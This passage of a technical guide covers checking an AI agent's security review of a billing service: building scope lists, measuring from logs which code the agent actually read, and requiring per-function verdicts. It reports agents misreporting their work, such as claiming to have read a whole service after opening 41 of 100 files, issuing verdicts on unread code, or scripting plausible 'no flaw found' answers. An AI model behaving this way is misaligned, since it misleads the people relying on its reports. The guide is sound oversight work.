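Tufano and colleagues studied a situation closer to checking an agent's work. Their 29 participants, nearly all professional developers, produced 72 reviews under three conditions: working alone, starting from a review by GPT-4, and starting from a review that listed every problem planted in the code. The researchers wrote that last review themselves and used ChatGPT to reword it, but told participants it was automatically generated.

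| | Working alone | Starting from GPT-4's review |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported, average | 7.7 | 11.8 |
| Planted problems found, median | 50% | 50% |
| Total time, average | 42 minutes | 56 minutes |
| Confidence out of 5, average | 3.5 | 3.7 |

Reviewers who were given GPT-4's reviews wrote longer final reviews but were no better at finding the planted problems. The differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant. Two outside developers rated the severity of each problem from 1 to 3. The planted problems averaged 2.2, and the extra ones that GPT-4 suggested averaged 1.6. The problems GPT-4 missed included a critical bug in a number-conversion program, which used base 8 where it needed base 16.

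GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the planted problems on average, so the final figure of 50% suggests that people added only about 8 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of the problems GPT-4 missed. If they had searched as well as the developers who worked alone, and if the remaining problems were no harder than the rest, they would have found half of the missing 58%, bringing the total to 71%.

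This calculation is rough because it mixes averages with medians, and the problems that GPT-4 missed may also have been harder for people to find. But the places where people commented support the same conclusion. Developers who started from a review mostly commented on the lines it mentioned, while those working alone commented on a wider variety of places. For one program, three people working alone raised a total of eight issues on lines that neither of the other two had mentioned, compared with three such issues from the three people who started from GPT-4's review.

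The third condition is useful because it simulates a much better AI reviewer. Participants kept nearly all of the correct comments, but they still took 57 minutes on average and were no more confident than people working alone. Because this review included every planted problem, the experiment could not show whether people would notice a rare omission in an otherwise excellent one.

Tufano and colleagues warn that the study, with 24 reviews in each condition, may have been too small to detect moderate effects. Most of the planted problems concerned code quality, such as duplicated code or misleading documentation, and a developer looking for security flaws might search differently.

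AI reviewers have become much better at finding bugs since GPT-4. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested agents on 1,000 changes to open-source programs, each of which had introduced a bug that people later confirmed. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its first five comments 71.9% of the time. Five months earlier, the best figure was 47.7%.

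A reviewer today therefore has fewer omissions to find, but they are probably harder to find. Yang and colleagues found that agents did worse on complex changes and on bugs that require reasoning about several parts of a program. The agents also did much worse on one company's private code, where understanding a bug more often required knowledge of the project.

People can still catch bugs that an agent misses. Human reviewers had caught some of the bugs in the test before the change went into the program, and the best agent missed 20.4% of those. The rest had slipped past human review, and the agent found 64.2% of them. The agent and the people evidently missed partly different bugs, so a second look is worthwhile if the person does more than retrace the agent's findings. For this reason, Tufano and colleagues recommend that people inspect the code before they see an automated review.

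Reviewers may also be less careful than they think. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software professionals as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. They varied which participants saw the label on each passage so they could compare reactions to identical code.

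Participants looked at labelled code for longer, by as much as 60% for one complex 25-line passage, and many said they had reviewed it more thoroughly. But the length of their eye movements did not change. Shorter movements usually mean closer, line-by-line reading, so participants seem to have spent the extra time without reading more closely. The study did not measure how many bugs they found, and it labelled code rather than reviews of code. Still, like the people who denied that file order had affected them, these participants judged their own attention poorly, so a reviewer's feeling of having been thorough is not good evidence that they were.

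None of these experiments reproduces the decision about the billing service. To do that, researchers would need to give people an agent's security report that deliberately omits some known flaws in the code, then count how many accept it. No such experiment appears to have been published by late 2026. The existing evidence gives reason to expect that many people would accept the report, but it isn't enough to estimate how many.

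### Why highlighting cannot mark missing code

Since people look where a tool points, the tool could point to the parts it is unsure about. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues tested this idea in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023). They gave 30 programmers up to ten minutes to correct each of three short programs written by Codex, an early OpenAI coding model. They compared plain code with two kinds of highlighting. One marked tokens (words, symbols or pieces of them) that Codex had given a low probability. The other marked tokens that earlier programmers had often changed when correcting the same code.

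Highlighting unlikely tokens did not help. It often marked correct code, because a model may give each of several good variable names a low probability. Programmers made far more edits where the highlights were based on earlier corrections, changing or removing about 65% of the highlighted tokens and 13% of the others, partly because those highlights marked actual mistakes. The programs passed 50% of tests with these highlights and 38% with none, but the difference was not statistically significant.

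One of the programs was supposed to convert numbers to base 7, but it added an unwanted zero to every answer. The better highlighting marked only that zero. Deleting it made the program pass all the tests, but the program still failed in one unusual case that neither the tests nor the highlighting covered.

Both methods give a score to each token in the code, so they cannot score a token that is not there. The flaw in the billing service's invoice route shows why this matters for security:

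```python
def show_invoice(user, number):
    invoice = find_invoice(number)
    return invoice
```

To repair the function, a developer adds `require_access(user, invoice.account)` before the last line and leaves the existing lines unchanged. A tool that predicts which tokens a programmer will change should not mark any of those lines, because each one is correct. It could mark the whole function as missing a check only if it had already detected that the function needed one, in which case the agent has found the flaw and can report it.

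A tool that highlights parts of a report could mark a sentence in which the agent sounds unsure, but it would have no sentence to mark for a file the agent never opened. Using another AI model to look for gaps only partly solves this problem, because omissions tend to be harder to judge than false statements for models too.

People can notice an omission when they have something to compare the work with. In the eye-tracking study, the labels included the request that had supposedly produced the code. Seven participants treated this request as a specification, looking back and forth between it and the code to check that they matched. Khojah and colleagues did not test whether this helped participants find more flaws, but the comparison gave them a way to notice missing features that reading the code alone would not. A reviewer of the billing service can similarly check the agent's work against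 a list of the service's 120 entry points. If the agent never examined the queue that supplies payment records, the row for that queue will be blank.

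## Listing what the review should have covered

The reviewer has to build the scope list from the program itself, preferably before reading the agent's report. A list copied from the report would have rows only for what the agent mentioned, so if the agent skipped the payment queue, there would be no blank row to show the omission.

### Existence and completeness in auditing

Financial auditors have the same problem. A company's accounts can include sales that never happened, and can also leave out debts it owes. *AS 1105*, a standard from the PCAOB, which sets the rules for audits of US public companies, treats these as failures of two separate claims. *Existence* means that the items in the accounts are real, and *completeness* means that everything that belongs in the accounts is there.

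To test existence, an auditor picks a sale from the books and looks for outside evidence of it, such as a shipping document. To test completeness, the auditor starts from the shipping documents and looks for each shipment in the books. PCAOB's *AS 2315* explains that an auditor could not find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. For the same reason, auditors can't rely on customers' confirmations of their recorded debts to reveal unrecorded ones.

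| Test | Start from | Look for | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence, in accounts | A recorded sale | A shipping document | The sale never happened |
| Completeness, in accounts | A shipping document | A recorded sale | The books leave out the sale |
| Existence, in a security review | A finding in the report | The flaw in the code | The finding is a false alarm |
| Completeness, in a security review | An entry point in the program | A mention in the report | The report leaves out the entry point |

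Suppose the agent's report covers 100 of the billing service's 120 entry points. A reviewer who checks ten of those 100 cannot come across any of the other 20, however careful the check. If the reviewer instead picks ten at random from all 120, the chance of picking at least one that the report leaves out is

1 − (100/120 × 99/119 × … × 91/111) ≈ 85%

Auditors may use lists that the company prepared, but the PCAOB requires them to test whether those lists are accurate and complete, or to test the company's controls over them. It also says that asking the company's staff is not sufficient evidence by itself. Likewise, an agent's own inventory of the billing service can be useful, but the reviewer needs to compare it with a list from another source, not just ask the agent whether it covered everything.

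### Building the scope list

1. Fix the version. Record the commit (the identifier of one exact state of the repository) that the agent reviewed. Otherwise, a route that developers added the next day will look like an omission. OpenAI's scanner walkthrough also records a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file.

2. List the files from version control. In Git, `git ls-tree -r --name-only` followed by the commit prints every file in that version, including hidden files that some search tools skip. Git shows a submodule, which is a second repository placed inside the first, as a single line, so its files need a list of their own.

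3. Extract the functions with a parser, a program that analyses code according to the language's grammar. A text search for function definitions would also match comments and quoted text. Record each function's file, name, and first and last lines, because the comparison with the log will need them.

4. List the entry points and the function that handles each one. Web routes come from the framework's routing table, queue consumers from the code that subscribes to queues, scheduled jobs from the scheduler's configuration, and command-line handlers from the code that defines the commands. *A Grounded Theory Based Approach to Characterize Software Attack Surfaces* (2021) gives a longer catalogue that can jog the memory. It includes RSS feeds, PDF and calendar files, and repositories that users create and the program later loads.

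5. Add the parts that are easy to forget: configuration, infrastructure code (files that define servers, networks and permissions), dependencies (packages written by others), generated code and code behind feature flags. A feature flag is a switch that turns part of a program on or off, and someone may turn it on the day after the review. Generated code may be absent from version control because the build process creates it.

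6. Record every exclusion, with a reason and the name of the person who decided it.

For a Python program, the third step takes a few lines:

```python
import ast

tree = ast.parse(open(path).read())
for node in ast.walk(tree):
    if isinstance(node, (ast.FunctionDef, ast.AsyncFunctionDef)):
        print(path, node.name, node.lineno, node.end_lineno)
```

Here `node.lineno` is the line containing `def`. Python programs often declare a function's route and login check in *decorators*, lines starting with `@` just above the function, so the reviewer should extend the range upwards to include them.

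The reviewer can ask an agent to write such scripts, as long as it works in a separate session and has not seen the report. The reviewer can then read the scripts and run them again.

Exclusions need a name because each one makes the scope list shorter and so makes coverage look better. Suppose the repository contains 60 test files besides the service's 400:

| Excluded | Reason | Decided by |
|---|---|---|
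| 60 test files | The build leaves them out of the deployed service | A. Mensah |
| 8 scheduled jobs | "Internal only" | R. Lindqvist |

The first reason is easy to confirm from the build configuration. The second is weak because an internal job may process customer-supplied data. The reviewer knows whom to ask because the names are recorded.

An exclusion that suits one purpose can be wrong for another. *OASIS* (2026) describes a tool that writes documentation for web services from their source code, skipping test files, build outputs and third-party code that isn't directly related to the service. Third-party code matters much more in a security review, because an attacker can exploit a flaw in a package as readily as one in the company's own code. If another team already checks the packages, the reviewer can exclude them and name that team.

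### Comparing the list with the report

The billing service has no command-line handlers, so its 120 entry points are of three kinds. The comparison comes out as follows:

| Kind of entry point | On the scope list | In the agent's report | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web routes | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Queue consumers | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Scheduled jobs | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 120 | 100 | 20 |

The report covers 100% of web routes but only 83% of entry points. The nightly job that takes payment records from a queue could belong in either of the last two rows. The reviewer counts it once, as a queue consumer, because the outside data arrives through the queue.

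The reviewer can learn more from which entry points are missing than from the percentage. If the agent had run out of time, it would probably have missed some web routes too. Since two whole kinds of entry point are missing, the agent may have looked only for web routes. The reviewer can now send the agent back with 20 named functions to examine, which is much more useful than telling it to be thorough.

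Ordinary code can make the comparison once each entry point has an identifier:

```python
missing = scope - reported
unknown = reported - scope
```

`scope` and `reported` are sets of identifiers, and `missing` contains the 20 omissions. `unknown` should be empty. If it isn't, either the agent described an entry point that doesn't exist or the scope list is incomplete, so the comparison also checks the reviewer's work. The handling function's file and name are a better identifier than the web address, because the agent might write `/invoices/{id}` where the code has `/invoices/<number>`.

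OpenAI's walkthrough applies a check like this while the agents are still working. Two scanners produce a list of possible flaws, or candidates, each with an identifier. A manager agent passes the candidates to specialist agents and cannot finish until every candidate has an assessment. Ordinary Python code checks that the specialists review each candidate exactly once, and it stops the review if an identifier is unknown, duplicated or missing. In the published run, the workflow assessed all ten candidates. It confirmed six, dismissed two and left two open for lack of evidence.

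The check guarantees that the agents deal with every item on the list, but the list comes from the scanners. A flaw that neither scanner flags has no identifier, so nothing would appear to be missing. OpenAI's code partly allows for this by marking a review with no candidates as partial instead of passing it. For the billing service, the reviewer could apply the same check to the 120 entry points and require a written result for each, including those where the agent finds nothing.

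### Agents that make a list before they audit

GitHub Security Lab, a research team at the code-hosting company GitHub, builds listing into its audits. It uses *taskflows*, files that divide a job into a series of smaller tasks for a model. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* explains that with one big prompt, models often fail to complete complex jobs properly and can leave out steps. The audit begins with four listing tasks:

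- divide the repository into components according to what they do
- find each component's entry points and how untrusted data can reach them
- add details of the web entry points, such as the path and the type of request
- list what users can do in normal operation

The list of user actions helps the model tell vulnerabilities from intended behavior. For example, a tool built to run its user's scripts isn't vulnerable just because that user can make it run a command.

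The taskflows save these lists in a database. Another task then suggests likely kinds of vulnerability for each component, and a final task, starting with a fresh context, audits each suggestion. Across 40 repositories, the model suggested 1,003 issues and judged 139 of them to be real vulnerabilities. Removing duplicates left 91. The team checked these by hand and judged 19 serious enough to report.

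According to GitHub Security Lab's project page, the results table has a column that marks the likely vulnerabilities. The unmarked rows show which suggestions the agent looked into and rejected. But each row is a suggested issue in a component, so the agent could still leave an entry point unexamined if no suggestion concerned it. A reviewer would need to compare the audit notes with the separate list of entry points.

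GitHub's researchers don't assume that the model's lists are complete. One of them, Peter Stöckli, told Zorz (2026) in *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* that the team seldom discards the lists but sometimes adds data from other sources.

There is good evidence that working from a list also improves the review itself. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool whose agents first map a web application's routes, then audit them one by one. For each route, the map records where the code declares it, which function handles it, what authorization checks apply, what data it reads from the request, and which sensitive operations it reaches, such as database queries.

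The researchers tested the tool on 30 published access-control flaws from 25 applications. The median application had 220 routes, and the largest had 999. The tool found 19 of the 30 flaws, while an agent that used the same model without this structure found 3. By testing the parts of the tool separately, the researchers traced the improvement in recall to the route-by-route work. They point out that an agent told only to look for flaws reads whatever draws its attention and leaves no record of what it didn't read.

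The tool still missed 11 flaws, and a model that checked its findings confirmed only 51% of them, so the higher recall came with many findings to sort through. Its agents also draw the map themselves, and if they overlook a route while mapping, they won't audit it. The finished audit will still look complete, so a reviewer needs a separate list of what it should have covered.

### The Common Criteria coverage requirement

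Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. Under it, a developer writes a functional specification that describes the interfaces to the product's security functions. The developer also shows which tests exercise which interfaces, and can use a simple table to do so.

Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) distinguishes between accuracy and completeness in a table that matches tests to interfaces. The table is accurate if the tests correspond to the interfaces beside them. It is complete only if every interface in the specification has a test, so an interface without one is a visible gap. The rule does not require every test to correspond to an interface, because its purpose is to find untested interfaces. Auditors test for completeness in the same way, using shipping documents instead of interfaces.

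How much an evaluator must check depends on the assurance level. *Scheme Note 15* (2021), from the Swedish certification body CSEC, explains that evaluators need not check the coverage of the developer's tests at level 1. At level 2, they check that the coverage table is accurate, and at levels 3 to 5 they also check that it is complete.

CSEC also says that evaluators must test each behaviour a specification describes. One test per interface is not enough, because developers often describe all of a product's security functions under a few broad interfaces. Similarly, the billing service's scope list should have a row for each combination of address and request type, because the code that shows an invoice and the code that deletes it may check access differently. If the list had a single row for "web interface", the agent could fill it in after examining only one route.

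The standard itself had the same difficulty. Its strictest coverage requirement called for proof that tests covered every interface completely, but the specification used for that proof could lack full details of effects and error messages. Common Criteria's *Final Interpretation for RI # 180* (2005) notes that an evaluator would then be unable to tell whether the developer had met the requirement.

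### What a list made from source code misses

Listing entry points from source code is straightforward when each route has its own declaration. It gets harder when the program creates routes as it starts. Suppose the billing service, which uses the Python framework Flask, receives notices from seven payment providers:

```python
for provider in settings.PROVIDERS:
    app.add_url_rule(f"/callback/{provider}",
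                     view_func=HANDLERS[provider])
```

These lines create seven routes. A search for the usual `@app.route` decorator finds none of them, and a search for `add_url_rule` finds one line. The provider names are in a settings file, and the program looks up each handling function in a table called `HANDLERS`. *Dynamic dispatch* means choosing which function to call while the program is running.

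Newer kinds of software can cause the same problem. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) examines servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI models to call outside tools. Static analysers, which check code without running it, recognise the explicit routes of Flask and similar frameworks well, but they often miss entry points in these servers because the servers register and dispatch their tools in many different styles.

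Calls between functions are also hard to trace. A *call graph* maps which functions call which others, and a reviewer might use one to exclude code that nothing seems to call. *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness* (2026) gives a small Java program that picks a class by name while running, a technique called reflection. The analysis tool OPAL omits the resulting call from its graph without warning that the graph is incomplete, so an analyst may wrongly conclude that the called code is unreachable. In earlier research, OPAL handled only 6 of 16 reflection tests.

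Such gaps are common in real programs. *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis* (2024) cites an earlier comparison in which the static call graphs of 62 out of 92 Android apps lacked calls that occurred when the apps ran. In JavaScript, the largest cause of missed calls is code that computes property names at runtime, according to *Automatic Root Cause Quantification for Missing Edges in JavaScript Call Graphs* (2022). It is therefore a poor idea to leave a function off the scope list just because it has no visible caller.

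### Comparing two lists

Running the program avoids some of these problems. In Flask, the command `flask routes` loads the application and prints the routes it has registered, including any that a loop created. But it prints only the routes that exist under the current settings, so it omits a route behind a disabled feature flag. Similarly, *The Dynamics of Software Composition Analysis* (2019) notes that tracing which functions run during tests handles every language feature but misses code that the tests don't reach.

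Because the two methods fail for different reasons, a reviewer should use both and investigate the differences. For the billing service's web routes, the result might be:

| Where the route appears | Routes | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Both lists | 89 | Ordinary routes |
| Source search only | 4 | A feature flag is off in the test environment |
| Running program only | 7 | The loop creates a route for each payment provider |

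A search of the source code found 93 routes, and the running program listed 96. Either number could have been mistaken for the total, but only the combined list includes all 100.

*Who you gonna call?* (2017) compared lists in this way for the web addresses that Android apps contact. In the code of the app Pocket, the researchers found 28 endpoints that they couldn't trigger by using the app. In other apps, they also found addresses in unused library code. An item that appears only in the source may therefore be a real entry point that is hard to reach, or it may be dead code. The reviewer should keep it on the list until someone establishes which it is, then record any exclusion in the usual way.

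A simple count can also expose gaps in a list made by a model. In *OASIS*, a model lists a service's routes while a separate program counts them by matching patterns typical of each framework. If the model's list is shorter than the count, the tool shows the model where the matches are. The count is a minimum, since the patterns can miss routes too. The two methods also share a weakness because both work from the same source files.

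A list built from the repository and one built from the test system can agree and still both be wrong, because a queue that exists only in production might appear in neither. A better check is a record that the service's own code didn't produce, such as the cloud provider's list of queues or the web gateway's record of incoming requests. If the cloud account has 13 queues that feed the billing service and the scope list has 12 consumers, the reviewer needs to find out what reads the thirteenth.

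## Checking what the agent read

A reviewer can calculate coverage by comparing the scope list with the log, without relying on the agent's summary. In one security audit that Smyth and colleagues ran, Claude Fable 5 told the user, "I read the full service source". According to its log, it had opened 41 of the 100 files. Three of the four files with planted flaws were among the 59 it had not opened, and its report included none of the four flaws.

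### Levels of evidence

A log can contain anything from very weak to fairly strong evidence that an agent examined a function:

| Level | What the log contains | What this establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named in a listing | The name of the function's file, for example in a directory listing | The agent had the chance to learn that the file exists | Everything about the code |
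| One line seen | At least one line of the function, often from a search | Part of the code reached the agent | What the other lines do |
| Read in full | Every line of the function | The agent had the whole function in front of it | Whether it understood the code |
| Discussed in a written judgement | A statement by the agent about this function | The agent made a claim that someone can check | Whether the claim is true |
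| Exercised by a test | A test that ran the function, and the result | How the function behaved with those inputs | How it behaves with others |

Someone checking an agent's log can easily mistake a mention of a function for evidence that the agent read its code. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) describes a log viewer that guards against this mistake by using different marks for steps where the agent read a function's code and steps where only the function's name came up.

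Agents also read at least one line of every file much more often than they read every file in full. In OverclaimBench, they touched every file in 32.1% of runs, but read every distinctive line in only 19.3%. *ContextBench* (2026) found a similar gap when agents repaired bugs. The open-source agent OpenHands, running GPT-5, retrieved on average 73% of the files that experts considered necessary for a repair, but only 51% of the necessary functions and classes.

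The value of a passing test as evidence depends on who wrote it and what it checks. *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) argues that a record of an agent's work should distinguish the project's own tests from scripts that the agent wrote. An agent that misunderstands a function may write a test that contains the same misunderstanding.

The project's own tests can also miss a lot. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) made 500 changes that stopped programs from behaving as documented. They kept only changes that the existing tests missed.

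A test can also run a function whose code the agent never saw, so the reviewer should record each level separately. "Read in full" is the most useful level for coverage, because a program can check it from the log and many flaws are visible only when several lines are read together. In `charge_batch`, for example, the access check looks fine until one sees the loop below it.

### Calculating coverage

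1. Collect the tool outputs from the main agent and all its subagents. Count the subagents that the main agent started, and make sure there is a record for each. The software that runs the agents must save these records where the agents cannot alter them. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) treats a claim as undecidable if the evidence needed to settle it is missing, so code that only an unrecorded subagent might have read should count as unread.

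2. Set aside everything except the outputs. The agent's messages and commands show what it said or tried to do, not what it received. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), which measures how much relevant text search agents retrieve, likewise gives no credit for text that the agents generated themselves.

3. Match the returned lines to files at the commit on the scope list. Many tools print the file's path and line numbers, which makes this easy. When they don't, a line such as `return None` could have come from dozens of files. Smyth and colleagues avoid the problem by counting only lines that appear in a single file. To account for the remaining lines, a reviewer can use these distinctive lines as anchors and match their neighbours in order.

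4. Map the lines to functions, using the first and last line of each function on the scope list.

5. Subtract the functions that the agent read in full from the scope list.

6. Sort the remaining functions by risk.

The fourth and fifth steps need very little code:

```python
def read_in_full(f):
    return all((f.path, n) in seen
               for n in range(f.first, f.last + 1))

full = {f for f in scope if read_in_full(f)}
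unread = scope - full
```

Here `scope` is the set of functions on the scope list, and `seen` contains the path and line number of every line that reached the main agent or a subagent. Because `seen` is a set, a line that two subagents read counts once.

The three coverage figures are:

file coverage = files with at least one line seen / files on the scope list

line coverage = lines seen / lines in the files on the scope list

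function coverage = functions read in full / functions on the scope list

### Cases that can distort the count

Many tools limit the length of their output, so an agent may ask for 900 lines and receive 500. Only those 500 lines should count as read. Some tools keep the beginning and end of a long output and drop the middle, so the program needs to check which lines arrived, not just how many.

A search hit adds one line to line coverage, but the agent hasn't read the rest of the surrounding function unless the search also printed those lines.

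On a long job, the agent's software may replace older material with a summary to make room in the context window. Smyth and colleagues still count the original material as read, which is reasonable because coverage measures what the agent received. But if the agent judges a function after its code has left the context, it is relying on the summary or a kind of memory. If the log shows when the software made each summary, the program can flag functions that the agent read before a summary and judged afterwards without rereading.

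Agents may also edit files during a review, for example to add logging while they test a suspected flaw. This shifts the line numbers, and a later read may return code that the agent wrote. Matching the text the agent read against the fixed commit mostly solves both problems, because the original lines still match and added lines usually don't. A simpler solution is to give the agent a read-only copy to review and a separate copy for experiments.

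### The billing service

Suppose the log for the billing service gives these results:

| Unit | On the scope list | Covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files touched | 400 | 320 | 80% |
| Lines seen | 36,000 | 26,100 | 72.5% |
| Functions read in full | 3,000 | 2,100 | 70% |

The agent said it had reviewed the whole service, but there were 900 functions it did not read in full. The 80 files it never opened contain 600 of them. The other 300, including `charge_batch`, are in files it did open, so a reviewer who checked only for unopened files would miss them.

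The reviewer now sorts the 900, placing each function in the first group that fits:

| Unread functions | Number |
|---|---|
| Handle an entry point | 26 |
| Check access, or handle money, passwords or personal data | 94 |
| Other functions with a known caller | 430 |
| No known caller | 350 |

The first group includes the 20 queue consumers and scheduled jobs that were missing from the agent's report. The other six functions in that group handle web routes that the report lists as reviewed, but the agent received none of their code, so those six entries are overclaims. The third group comes last because its functions are probably harder to reach, but it stays on the list because tools often fail to find a function's callers.

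The reviewer sends back all 900 functions, starting with the riskiest. The reviewer gives the agent the commit and each function's file and line numbers, and tells it to read every line and return a verdict on each function. The reviewer could also tell the agent to divide the list among subagents, which increased the amount of code read in OverclaimBench. Asking the agent whether it had read these functions the first time would be less useful, because the reviewer would have to check that answer too.

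When the agent finishes, the reviewer runs the same program on the second log. Suppose it shows that the agent read 870 of the 900 functions in full. Combined coverage is then

(2,100 + 870) / 3,000 = 99%

But the agent returned 900 verdicts, so 30 of them are for functions it had not fully read. The reviewer rejects those 30 and looks for the reason. If 22 of the functions are near the end of one long file, the tool probably cut off its output, and the agent can reread that file in smaller pieces. If the other eight are in one folder, a subagent may have skipped it. The reviewer can send these functions back a third time or read them without the agent.

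### A verdict for every function

If the agent has to return a verdict on every function, including those where it found nothing, a skipped function leaves a blank row in the results. The agent also has to say something specific about code it would otherwise not have mentioned, and the reviewer can check what it says.

Each record should contain the function's location, the log entry where the agent received its code, the verdict and a reason:

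| Function | Log entry | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `show_invoice` | 88 | Flaw | Returns an invoice without checking whose it is |
| `charge_batch` | 412 | No flaw found | Checks access to each account before charging it |
| `apply_refund` | None | No flaw found | Validates its input |
| `load_statement` | None | Not examined | The tool cut off the file |

The record for `apply_refund` is an overclaim, and a program can catch it because no log entry contains the function's code. The record for `charge_batch` passes that test because the agent did receive all four lines, but its reason is false. A person can catch this by comparing the reason with the code.

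The form needs to include "not examined" as an answer, which the agent gives for `load_statement`. If the only options are "flaw" and "no flaw found", an agent that runs out of time has to make up answers to complete the form.

An agent can still fill in the whole table without doing the work. It could list the function names and write a short script that enters "no flaw found" beside each one, with a plausible reason based on the name. A function called `validate_card` would get "validates the card number". Several checks make this harder to get away with:

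- Reject any verdict that the agent wrote before it received the function's code.
- Look for the same reason repeated across many functions, or hundreds of verdicts from a single command.
- Require each reason to quote the line it depends on, and have a program confirm that the line is in that function.

These checks catch careless shortcuts, but a script can also copy a line from each function. A detailed reason doesn't guarantee careful work either. In one proof from OverclaimBench's proof review, only the flawed step lacked a justification, yet reports that approved the proof stated that every step had one.

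### Tracing claims back to the log

Some statements in a report concern more than one function. If the agent writes that the billing service verifies the signature on every payment notice, the reviewer may have to search thousands of log entries to find out what the agent based that claim on.

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a system that records those connections. The system keeps the agent's messages, tool calls and results, then groups them into steps and larger phases of work. Labelled links show, for example, that a command used a certain file, that a test checked a change, or that a result supports a claim. The reviewer can start from the statement about signatures, follow the links to the code the agent read, and see whether that included the code for all seven payment providers.

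In one of the system's two case studies, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for working with networks. The first version passed its tests. The agent then checked how similar functions handle missing nodes, added a safeguard and a test for it, and ran the tests again. In its final message, the agent mentioned one passing run, while the record showed which behaviour each test had checked.

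The case studies show how a reviewer could use such a record, but the researchers did not measure whether it makes reviewers faster or more accurate. A model creates the groups and links and can get them wrong, so the system keeps the original records available beside them.

There is some evidence on how well a model can judge whether a claim has support. Chen, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability*, tested a workflow that pairs each claim with its evidence and sends doubtful claims back to the author. It used 2,335 claims from existing fact-checking collections:

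| Claims | Total | Sent back |
|---|---|---|
| With contradictory, missing or mixed evidence | 1,435 | 1,270 (89%) |
| With good support | 900 | 295 (33%) |

The workflow identified the exact relation between claim and evidence 67.6% of the time, compared with 38.3% for the best method without an agent. The claims were not about code, so the rates could be quite different for a security report. If they were similar, the workflow would be a good way to pick claims for a person to check, but it would miss about one in nine bad claims.

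Simpler organisation of the agent's steps may also help. Sun and colleagues paired each tool call with its result and grouped related steps. In most settings across eight models, this made the models better at identifying decisions a user ought to check and at finding the evidence.

All these methods start from something the agent said or did, so they can show that a claim lacks support but cannot replace the scope list.

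### Long logs and good reviews

In *Agentic Code Review in the Terminal*, Charoenwet, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2026) analysed the logs of agents that review code and found that the agents spent substantial effort exploring the code and validating their results. Yet the successful reviews tended to have better planning and less validation afterwards. This is only an association, and difficult code may need more validation. Still, it is a reason to judge a review by how much of the scope list it covered rather than by the length of its log, even if the log contains thousands of tool calls.

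A good result can also come from poor work. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) cites a study in which 10.7% of successful coding runs had faults such as blind retries or missing checks. A reviewer who finds such faults in the log has more reason to doubt the agent's clean verdicts, even if all 12 of its findings are real.

### Code that the agent read but did not understand

The main limit of the coverage calculation is that an agent can receive every line of a function and still misunderstand it. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents' attempts to repair known bugs. In 60–69% of the failed attempts by five of the more capable models tested, run on two agent systems, the agent had edited at least half of the functions that needed changing. All five models are now well behind the best.

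Newer models have the same difficulty with security flaws. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, had eight models review 265 real changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into large programs such as Firefox and OpenSSL. The models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the vulnerabilities. In 68% of the misses, the agent flagged a file that contained the flaw but described the wrong problem.

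One of these changes was only nine lines long. It left curl, a widely used program for transferring data, with a reference to memory that it would later free. All eight agents reported something in the right file, but four described a memory leak and three a logic error. Someone reading a log would see that the agents had found the relevant file, but a developer who followed those seven explanations might still have left the vulnerability in place.

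The change given to the agents in this test nearly always included the file with the flaw. In a review of the whole billing service, the agent first has to find and read the right code, and the log can be used to check whether it did. But after the second run, `charge_batch` counts towards the 99% coverage even though the agent misread the access check and gave the function a clean verdict.

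## Checking that every kind of attack was considered

After its second run, the agent has read 99% of the billing service's functions in full, but it may have checked each one for only one kind of flaw. If it marks a route as clean because "the invoice number reaches the database as a parameter", it has ruled out only SQL injection.

The log can't show which kinds of attack the agent considered, because the agent receives the same lines of code whatever it is looking for. To look for injection, it follows the caller's text to the database, but to look for a missing authorization check, it has to work out who should be allowed to make the call and then check whether any line stops everyone else.

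What an agent finds also depends on what draws its attention. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) had agents review a real program that forwards requests to AI models. When the agents were also given a map of which functions call which, they found fewer secrets written to logs and more ways to make the server send requests to an address of the attacker's choosing. The mix shifted even where the total number of findings barely changed.

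### A grid of entry points and weakness classes

To see which kinds of attack the agent considered, the reviewer can draw a grid with the 120 entry points as rows and classes of weakness as columns. Each cell is then one attack vector. Here are three rows and three columns:

| Entry point | Authorization | Injection | File handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show an invoice | Flaw: never checks whose invoice it is | No flaw found: the query uses parameters | Does not apply: opens no files |
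| Upload a receipt | No flaw found: calls `require_access` first | No flaw found: the query uses parameters | No flaw found: the server chooses the file name |
| Change refund bank details | | No flaw found: the query uses parameters | Does not apply: opens no files |

Each verdict needs the same evidence as the agent's verdicts on functions, but the reason must be about the attack class in that column. A general remark such as "validates its input" is not enough, and the cell stays blank until the agent gives a suitable reason or the reviewer fills it in.

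An answer of "Does not apply" also needs a reason, because it removes the cell from the total. Many such reasons are easy to test. For example, if the agent writes that a route opens no files, a script can search the function that handles the route, and the functions it calls, for file operations.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, uses a similar grid on its own code, with areas of a program as rows. Its *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes a "Gapfill" agent that looks for cells with little testing and creates new tasks for them. The system also repeats any search that finds nothing, since a very quick, empty result often means that something crashed. Cloudflare warns that a temporary service error can arrive as ordinary text and look like completed work, so a reviewer should check that no failed task has been counted as testing a cell.

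### Choosing the columns

There is no complete list of weakness classes, so the reviewer has to combine several incomplete ones.

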